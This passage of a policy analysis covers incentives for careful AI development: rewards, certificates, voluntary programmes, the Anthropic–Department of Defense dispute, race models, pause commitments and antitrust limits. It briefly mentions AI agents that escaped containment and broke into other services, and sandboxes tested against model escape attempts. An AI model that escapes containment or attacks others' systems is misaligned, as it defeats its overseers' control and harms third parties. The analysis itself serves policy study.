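| Preference in government purchasing | Taxpayers, if the preferred model costs more or does less | A certificate or an audit | Find a lenient certifier, or submit a safer model than the ones it uses elsewhere |
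| Tax credits for safety research | Taxpayers | Accounts of what the company spent, and on what | Relabel ordinary product research as safety research |
| Guaranteed markets | Taxpayers, but only if someone delivers | A product that passes a test fixed in advance | Build something that passes the test and does little else |
| Public recognition | Almost nobody | The judgement of experts, or a high score | Win with one visible project and cut corners on the rest |

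A reward encourages care only if careful developers are more likely than careless ones to get it, so the last column of the table matters as much as the size of the reward.

### Trusting some developers more than others

The EU already offers a form of lighter supervision to developers that sign its Code of Practice. Herbosch notes that the European Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories keep to the code, and that they can count on "increased trust". The Commission hasn't explained in much detail what that trust will mean in practice.

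Lighter oversight of trusted companies is a better reward for care if it means less paperwork rather than fewer checks. In the earlier example, careless developers had a 30% chance of being punished and careful ones had a 5% chance. If the fine is $400 million and the overseer halves its examinations of trusted companies, halving those chances, a careful company saves $10 million in expected fines and a careless one saves $60 million, six times as much. Reducing paperwork avoids this problem because it saves both companies roughly the same amount.

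The Commission has so far continued to scrutinise companies that signed the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and both still had to answer questions about their escaped agents.

Herbosch suggests extending the same trust to developers that report all their incidents. The AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and mostly monitor them instead of punishing them. An embarrassing report is better evidence of care than a signature, because the developer has something to lose by making it. But the Office can't tell whether a developer has reported everything. After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, it could have seemed fully open until outsiders connected it to the attack on RubyGems.

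Faster review could be worth much more to a developer than less paperwork. The invented developer that gained $300 million by releasing a model four weeks early would value each week at about $75 million. But faster review is only a reward if developers have to wait for it, and neither the EU's AI Act nor the US state laws require approval before a frontier model's release.

In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration began piloting a similar approach. It assessed the general quality culture of software companies, including Apple and Fitbit, so that those it trusted could face a shorter review of each product. It ended the pilot in 2022 after concluding that it would need new legal powers to run such a scheme.

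### The case for positive incentives

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that governments should reward safety now instead of waiting for the political will to require it. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes tax credits for safety research, credits for customers who buy certified AI, preference in government purchasing, and a presidential medal.

The argument for rewards is strongest where nobody yet knows what to require. Lawmakers can require every carmaker to fit seat belts only after someone has invented a good one, and Arbel thinks AI has no equivalent yet. Rewards can give companies a reason to look for one. What they find could later become part of the "reasonable care" that courts expect in negligence cases.

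Arbel also argues that subsidies make sense even for rich companies, because the aim is to change how they divide the money and computing power they already have. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but according to Arbel the team received only 1% to 2%. A tax credit could persuade a research director to assign one more team of engineers to safety work. It would follow the example of the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for research on rare diseases they had mostly ignored.

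Rewards may also influence behaviour that overseers cannot see. A developer's employees know about hundreds of small weaknesses that a regulator will never hear of. If safety work brings the company money and its staff prestige, the employees who already argue for it have a stronger case. A reward tied to purchases can also influence developers abroad, much as foreign manufacturers redesigned their appliances to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits.

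Arbel wrote in April 2026, when US politicians seemed hostile to any new mandate. Since then Illinois has passed its law, California has sued OpenAI and the Commission has gained the power to fine developers, so rewards are no longer the only realistic option. The arguments about unknown standards and unseen behaviour still hold.

The historical examples give only limited support for rewarding careful developers. Volvo voluntarily developed the three-point seat belt and gave away the design in 1959, nine years before US law required belts in new cars. But only about one in seven American drivers wore a seat belt in the early 1980s, and it took state laws to get most people to wear one.

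The Orphan Drug Act increased research on rare diseases, but the tax credit can't explain the whole increase, because the act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales. Companies also found a way to relabel research on common diseases. In *R&D Policy, Agency Costs and Innovation in Personalized Medicine* (2009), the economist Wesley Yin estimated that about half of the extra research went into rare subdivisions of common diseases. Some of those drugs were valuable, but Congress had meant to encourage research on neglected diseases.

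Arbel accepts that developers might pass off general research as safety research and proposes attestations and audits to prevent this. Arbel adds that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would make little economic sense. But relabelling needn't be elaborate, because much ordinary product research also raises scores on safety tests.

### How accurate does a reward have to be?

Suppose a government offers certified developers a purchasing preference worth $200 million. Its value as an incentive depends on who gets the certificate:

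| Careful developers that get it | Careless developers that get it | Incentive to take care |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | $140 million |
| 90% | 50% | $80 million |
| 60% | 20% | $80 million |
| 90% | 80% | $20 million |

In the first row, a careful developer can expect $180 million and a careless one $40 million, so being careful is worth $140 million. In the last row, a careless developer can expect $160 million, so most of the incentive is gone.

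Offering a larger reward is a poor way to make up for an unreliable certificate. At the reliability in the last row, the government would need a preference worth $1.4 billion to restore the original incentive. It would also reward more developers. Among five careful and five careless developers, an average of 5.5 would qualify in the first row and 8.5 in the last.

Better checking is much cheaper. Reducing careless developers' success rate from 80% to 20% adds $120 million to each developer's incentive. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderately thorough audit at $1 million or more.

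Even a certificate based on physical measurements can be easy to get. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested Energy Star, the government's label for efficient appliances. Its investigators invented 20 products and obtained the label for 15 of them, including an alarm clock that ran on petrol. The agencies that ran the label then began to require tests by outside laboratories. Arbel's proposed credit, perhaps 10% of what a customer spends on certified AI, would depend on properties such as resistance to deceptive behaviour, which are far harder to measure than electricity use.

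If a purchasing preference is meant to reward care, the certificate should cover both the version the government buys and how the company trains and contains its unreleased models.

Tax credits for safety research don't necessarily reward care, because a developer could publish excellent work on how models reason and still give outside testers only five days. Credits can also be poor value. Suppose a company already spends $100 million on safety research and a 20% credit persuades it to spend $120 million. The government pays $24 million for $20 million of extra research. Paying the credit only on spending above the previous year's level would cut the government's cost to $4 million for the same extra research, but it would also give the company less reason to increase its spending. Unless the government pays the credit in cash, a company with no taxable profit gets no immediate benefit.

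Guaranteed markets are the hardest of these rewards to obtain through paperwork alone. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, but only if regulators authorised it. A government could also promise to buy the first sandbox that withstands 1,000 staged escape attempts by the strongest available models. This would reward a product rather than a company's general conduct, but every developer could then use it.

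Arbel raises a related problem. A company that shares a safety technique pays to invent it, while its rivals copy it for free. Arbel proposes a patent that the inventor must license to everyone at a modest fee. Such a patent suits software better than a habit such as taking warnings seriously.

### What voluntary programmes achieved

Governments and industries have rewarded good conduct with trust and recognition for decades. Arbel cites the Voluntary Protection Programs run by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. Participating workplaces get a flag to fly and a listing on the agency's website. Their injury rates are about 50% below the average for their industries.

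OSHA also excuses them from routine inspections. But to qualify for the top level, a workplace generally needs to have an injury rate below its industry's average already. If half the workplaces in an industry have two injuries a year per 100 workers and the other half have six, the average is four. A programme that admits only the first group can report that its members have half the average injury rate, even if none of them has changed anything.

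In *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), GAO found that the programme's membership had more than doubled in five years and that OSHA's controls weren't good enough to ensure that only qualified workplaces belonged. At 12% of the sites, at least one injury or illness rate was above the industry average. GAO also checked the files on 30 sites where workers had died and found no record of what OSHA's regional staff had done about the sites' membership. OSHA had no measures for judging whether the programme made anyone safer.

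The programme may still have an effect. Some workplaces may improve to get in, and their managers may learn from other members. But the 50% figure can't show that effect, and the random inspections that Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied in California are much better evidence that an overseer reduced injuries.

The US Environmental Protection Agency ran a similar scheme, Performance Track, from 2000 to 2009. Factories and other facilities could join if they had a sound legal record, had a system for managing their environmental effects, and promised specific improvements. In return, the agency recognised them publicly and gave them low priority for routine inspections. The agency's inspector general sampled 30 members in 2007 and found that only two had met all their promises, though many had made progress.

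In *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014), Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash compared members with similar facilities that hadn't joined. They found little support for the agency's claim that the programme had attracted the top environmental performers. Members stood out more for their interest in dealing with government and the public. An AI programme could easily attract similar companies, with large policy teams and good relationships with officials.

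The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a harsher example. The industry's US trade association launched it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and community relations, but at first nobody outside the companies checked whether they did, and there were no explicit penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the industry from 1987 to 1996 and found that companies that polluted more were more likely to join, and that members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that an industry struggles to regulate itself without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can join and benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

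Later research had more mixed results. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two studies in 2013, using data up to 2001. One found that membership raised plants' toxic air pollution by about 16%, and the other that it cut industrial accidents by about two-thirds. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, a voluntary AI programme would improve the reliability of a company's products more than it would protect strangers whose servers the company's agents might attack.

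All three programmes accepted weak proof from applicants and were slow to remove members that no longer deserved the reward. An AI programme could ask for evidence of what a company has changed since it applied, keep inspecting members at random, and publish the name of any company it expels. Expulsion would also be a penalty, since customers and staff would notice a lost award more than one the company had never won.

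### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense

Governments can use their purchasing power to reward developers, but they can also use it to oppose a developer's limits on what customers may do. The clearest example is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. They disagree about whether Anthropic's limits were responsible caution or interference in military decisions.

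This account comes mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed the military some uses that it denied ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. Its terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

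In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, the department would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits.

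Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two separate laws. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

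#### The two sides' arguments

The department argues that elected leaders and military commanders should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that a supplier should have no veto. A commander needs to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael gave reasons to doubt that Claude would. He wrote that Anthropic could alter the model's weights and built-in restrictions, and that the company had wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that, in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception.

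Michael was also worried that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department took the episode as a sign that Anthropic might one day make its software stop working. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's position, makes a similar point. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who rely on it.

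Anthropic replies that it never claimed the right to make military decisions. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also thought that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. It stated both limits in its contract, and Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

The company also denies that it could sabotage an operation. Once Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic can't access it, change it or shut it down, and the department tests each new version before using it. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic didn't object to the use of Claude in the operation its executive had asked about.

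Both sides agree that the department may buy its AI from another company. They dispute whether it could legally go further and exclude Anthropic as a security risk.

#### Which court decided what

The case went to two courts because Congress sends challenges under one of the two laws directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. The courts reached opposite results:

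| | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, by Judge Rita Lin | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| What it reviewed | The designation under a defence purchasing law (10 U.S.C. § 3252), Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk under that law? | No | Yes |
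| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Did it deny Anthropic a fair process? | Yes | No |
| Effect | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The designation stays in force |

The law before Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit that description. The broader 2018 law covers "any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic had no remote off switch. But the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using old versions for ever. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

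The two rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with any real fear of sabotage. On the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here." Michael's memorandum also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the company had become a greater risk. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

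They also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the penalties took effect. The D.C. Circuit held that the department could hear from the company afterwards because of the need to act quickly. The court added that Anthropic had since made its case to the department and lost, so the lack of earlier notice no longer mattered.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's decision. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, because the word appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, it did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

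On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that have shown no hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also says it received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do. It argues that Hegseth's public attack on its "sanctimonious rhetoric" shows he was punishing its speech.

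The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

#### What it means for purchasing as a reward

Whatever the courts decide, the department has largely replaced Claude. In September its technology chief said that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In June a presidential memorandum required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. This protects commanders from a sudden loss of service, but it could delay a developer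 that wants to repair a dangerous fault.

Other developers now know that limiting how their systems are used can lose them far more than one contract. They would have less reason to trust a government's preference for buying from careful companies if that government could later treat one of their precautions as a threat. But it would be unreasonable to make a military buyer accept every restriction that a supplier calls a safety measure, since a company could also use that label for restrictions that reflect its political or commercial preferences.

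A legislature could deal with this by listing in advance the practices that earn the preference, such as testing, containment and incident reporting, and leaving limits on use to negotiation. The buyer could still reject terms it disliked, but could not label the supplier a security risk for offering them. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence spending bill before Congress in July included a similar rule, which would stop the government from designating an American company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

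## Keeping careful developers from losing to careless rivals

A company that wants to test a model for four weeks may settle for one week because a competitor is about to release first. Fines and rewards therefore have to outweigh the pressure from rivals as well as the ordinary cost of taking care.

### Why both developers may cut corners

Suppose two developers, A and B, are about to release similar models. Their profits, in an invented unit, depend on what both of them do:

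| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 50, B earns 120 |
| **A cuts corners** | A earns 120, B earns 50 | A earns 80, B earns 80 |

If B takes care, A earns 100 by also taking care but can earn 120 by cutting corners and reaching customers first. If B cuts corners, A earns 80 by doing the same and only 50 by being careful. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both end up with 80, because neither gains a lead and both pay for more accidents. If both had taken care, each would have earned 100.

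Researchers have for years described AI development as a "collective action problem". The philosopher Amanda Askell and co-authors used the term for the race to the bottom on safety, as quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026).

An overseer can change the outcome by adding an expected penalty for cutting corners:

| Expected penalty | Best choice if the rival is careful | Best choice if the rival is careless | Result |
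|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cut corners | Cut corners | Both cut corners |
| 25 | Take care | Cut corners | Both do whatever they expect of each other |
| 35 | Take care | Take care | Both take care |

With a penalty of 25, each developer will be careful only if it trusts the other to be careful too. The overseer can either raise the penalty above 30 or help each developer check what the other is doing.

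A reward for care works like a penalty of the same size, but a reward of 35 costs the overseer 70 when both developers earn it, while nobody pays a penalty that deters everyone. In practice, overseers make mistakes. If the overseer catches one careless developer in four and wrongly punishes one careful developer in twenty, the fine must exceed 150 to make care the better choice in every case.

A penalty that applies only to A leaves A worse off than no penalty. With a penalty of 35, A takes care while B cuts corners, so A's profit falls from 80 to 50 and B's rises to 120. This is the main worry about regulating developers in one country but not their rivals abroad.

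### How skill, numbers and knowledge affect a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race with only one winner. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first very powerful AI, and the chance that this AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. If it is unsafe, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

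The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI turns out to be safe. At maximum enmity, losing is as bad as a disaster. If every team also knows the others' skill, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead. A team that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.3 and still beat a runner-up that takes no precautions, but at any higher level the runner-up could overtake it. At a safety level of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%.

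The same lead lets the leader be safer when teams are less hostile to each other. If a team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6. The runner-up would then have to take so much risk to win that it prefers to let the leader finish.

In the most hostile case, the model's assumptions give these average chances of disaster:

| Teams | Range of skill | Nobody knows any team's skill, even their own | Everyone knows every team's skill |
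|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0 to 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0 to 2 | 60% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer together, while a wider range of skill makes it safer because the leader is usually further ahead. Surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know how their rivals are doing. A team that knows a competitor is just behind will drop nearly all its precautions, whereas a team that knows nothing must consider that it might win anyway and then have to live with its own AI.

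The result about knowledge gives overseers a reason to be careful about what they publish, but it doesn't count against transparency in general. It applies to knowledge of rivals' capabilities, which public benchmarks already reveal. The model has no regulator, audits or enforceable promises, so it can't be used to predict what happens when developers learn that their rivals really are taking precautions. In the payoff table with a penalty of 25, that knowledge allows both developers to be careful.

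### Punishments, rewards and voluntary promises

The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and colleagues have built a series of models of AI races in which developers copy whichever strategies earn the most. In *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020), careless developers work faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

Suppose carelessness makes a developer 50% faster, and the prize for winning is much larger than anything it earns along the way. The model then has three ranges of risk:

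- **Below 33%:** careless development spreads, and developers earn more on average than if everyone were careful.
- **Between 33% and 78%:** careless development still spreads, but everyone would be better off being careful.
- **Above 78%:** careful development spreads without regulation because careless developers lose too often.

If we count only the developers' own gains and losses, as the basic model does, regulation helps only in the middle range of risk. When the chance of disaster is below 33%, forcing everyone to be careful slows down progress that was worth the risk. But if each disaster also did outsiders harm equal to nine times the value of the prize, speed would be worth the risk only below about 3%. The case for leaving developers alone is therefore much weaker than in the basic model when an AI could attack other companies or help someone build a weapon.

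*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), by the same team, compared punishments that slow careless developers with rewards that speed up careful ones. Punishment could make careful development spread, but it also reduced innovation when it applied to risks worth taking. Rewards avoided that problem and in several scenarios produced development that was both safe and faster. An overseer could reward careful developers with quicker review or access to public computing power. Rewards of this kind would be a poor choice if the main danger is that the whole industry is moving too fast.

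The team's 2022 paper on voluntary safety commitments proposes another way to avoid over-regulation. Developers choose whether to make a binding promise to act safely, and only those who break it are sanctioned. They have a reason to promise when they would benefit from everyone being careful, while those working on low-risk products can carry on as before. In the short races the paper studies, this arrangement did better than punishing every risk-taker.

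SB 53's fines for developers that break their own frameworks partly resemble this scheme. However, a promise to be safe has a clear meaning in the model, whereas the promise in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was unclear.

A newer model from Han's group, in *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), adds users who decide whether to adopt an AI product and how often to check it. Safe products become widely used when the penalty for an unsafe product exceeds the extra cost of safety and it is still practical for users to check occasionally. If users trust developers completely, developers can gradually shift more risk onto them.

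The support for all these models comes from mathematics and computer simulations, not from data on how AI companies behave. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the interaction between firms, users and regulators as a question for future research, and proposes experiments to study it. An overseer can use the models to see which facts matter, such as the size of a lead or who bears the harm, but not to establish that a particular fine is large enough.

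### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

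The reasoning is that strict safeguards at one company achieve little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But the exception lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standard. If safeguards could be scored out of 100 and a rival released a model scoring 40, OpenAI could drop from 90 to 41 and still be more protective. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would stop it. A second dangerous model can also increase the risk, for instance because it has different weaknesses or more users.

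Anthropic's 2023 safety framework said the company would pause training, whatever its rivals did, if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause alone. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone.

Felstead quotes a later essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". The company argued that a pause by one developer would only change who was in front, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

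Anthropic's position makes sense for a developer that is willing to take care if others do, the middle row of the penalty table. It would also suit a company that simply wanted to keep going. Felstead points out that each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should continue. An outsider can't tell a sincere conditional promise from an insincere one until somebody meets the condition, and there is currently no agreed way to verify a pause.

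### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

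Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. It may lose much of its lead as a result, while the delay barely slows AI development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

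Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that sets this wait at 60 to 90 days for every company. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. The table sets their estimates beside the group's own:

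| Measure | Lifland's median forecast | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait for each new model | About 2 months later, for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days later |

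The waits have a limited effect because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures come from the same underlying model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The figures also depend on the assumption that developers keep to the waiting period throughout the phase of rapid progress, which Anthropic has not promised to do.

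Counting days of delay also misses some benefits. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will reduce a risk without changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. But Amodei's larger aim is to gain time for the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that began his campaign in September, he argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. None of the measures in the table would gain that much time.

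### The case against Anthropic's strategy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei defends competing at the frontier by arguing that a careful company can raise other companies' standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits joined because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. In the payoff table, being careful would become more profitable because it would attract better staff.

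The effect is plausible, but Amodei offers only his own account as evidence, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates may name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei also accepts that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, therefore thinks encouraging rivals to run both races is not worth it.

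A sharper attack came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), which accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. It says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff even though it "has quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

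The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, but also Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the movement to accelerate AI. They agree that Anthropic's image is misleading but disagree about what should happen. Some want the whole industry to stop, while others object mainly to Anthropic's influence over regulation.

The statement is right that Anthropic now promises less than it did in 2023. The word "quietly" is less fair, since the company published the February change. The charge of racing is harder to judge because it depends on what would happen if Anthropic stepped back, and neither side has good evidence on that. Anthropic's participation may reduce risk if its rivals would otherwise proceed just as fast with weaker safeguards, but it may increase risk if its products and share sale push those rivals to go faster.

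The dispute gives overseers a reason not to rely on one company's goodwill. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company asking the industry to slow down is also the one currently ahead. Even if Amodei, its chief executive, is completely sincere, his successor or impatient shareholders might not be.

### Binding everyone at the same time

An overseer's most direct remedy is to hold every frontier developer to the same minimum standard, with the same chance of punishment for breaking it, so that a careful company doesn't fall behind by complying. Laufer and colleagues showed that a weak rule for the firms that adapt these developers' models can backfire, so the standard has to bind the developers themselves.

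A minimum rule also limits the damage from clauses like OpenAI's. If the law requires safeguards of at least 70 out of 100, a careless rival can't give anyone a reason to drop to 41. Developers could still promise more than the minimum, knowing that their rivals would have to meet it too.

Different starting dates can undo some of this benefit. Suppose two developers each release a model every two months, and a new testing rule applies to one from January and to the other from July. The first has to delay three releases before the second delays any. A single date avoids this. The White House accord, for example, gave six companies the same deadline for hiring auditors. New companies may reach the frontier years after a law takes effect, so the fairest solution for them is to require compliance before they release their first frontier model.

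For dangerous capabilities, a shared trigger would work better than a date. The US government came close to using one in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks, then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities. Treating similar models alike was sensible, but Fortune noted that the government acted with few rules and little transparency. A developer couldn't have predicted which result would lead to a suspension or how long it would last.

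Felstead describes a more formal proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model and notifies the other developers, which pause development of similar models. Work resumes once the model meets defined safety thresholds. This removes the advantage that rivals would otherwise gain when a company honestly reports a failed test. It also gives companies a reason not to run the test, so somebody outside them would have to do the testing.

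### When may competitors agree to slow down?

If no law requires a pause, developers could agree on one among themselves, but that might break US competition law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. A promise between competitors not to develop or release products closely resembles an agreement to limit output.

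According to Felstead, the risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause:

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Poorly, because each can resume at any time |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Moderate | Better, if the auditor can see what each company does |
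| All sign an agreement with notification, checks and penalties | High | Best |

The features that would make a pause credible would also help to prove an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous engineering work. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damages.

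Developers already face this risk. On 21 September, about a week after Amodei's first essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The suit doesn't prove that they agreed to anything. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had publicly responded favourably to Amodei's plan, and even those responses might worry a cautious lawyer.

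AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline indicates that the administration suspects them of trying to keep out competitors. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

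Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could let the leading companies save money on research, keep prices high and stay ahead of newcomers in the name of safety. But the two requests that Ferguson finds suspicious are compatible. In the payoff table, a developer that wants both companies to be careful could achieve this through either a rule or an enforceable agreement.

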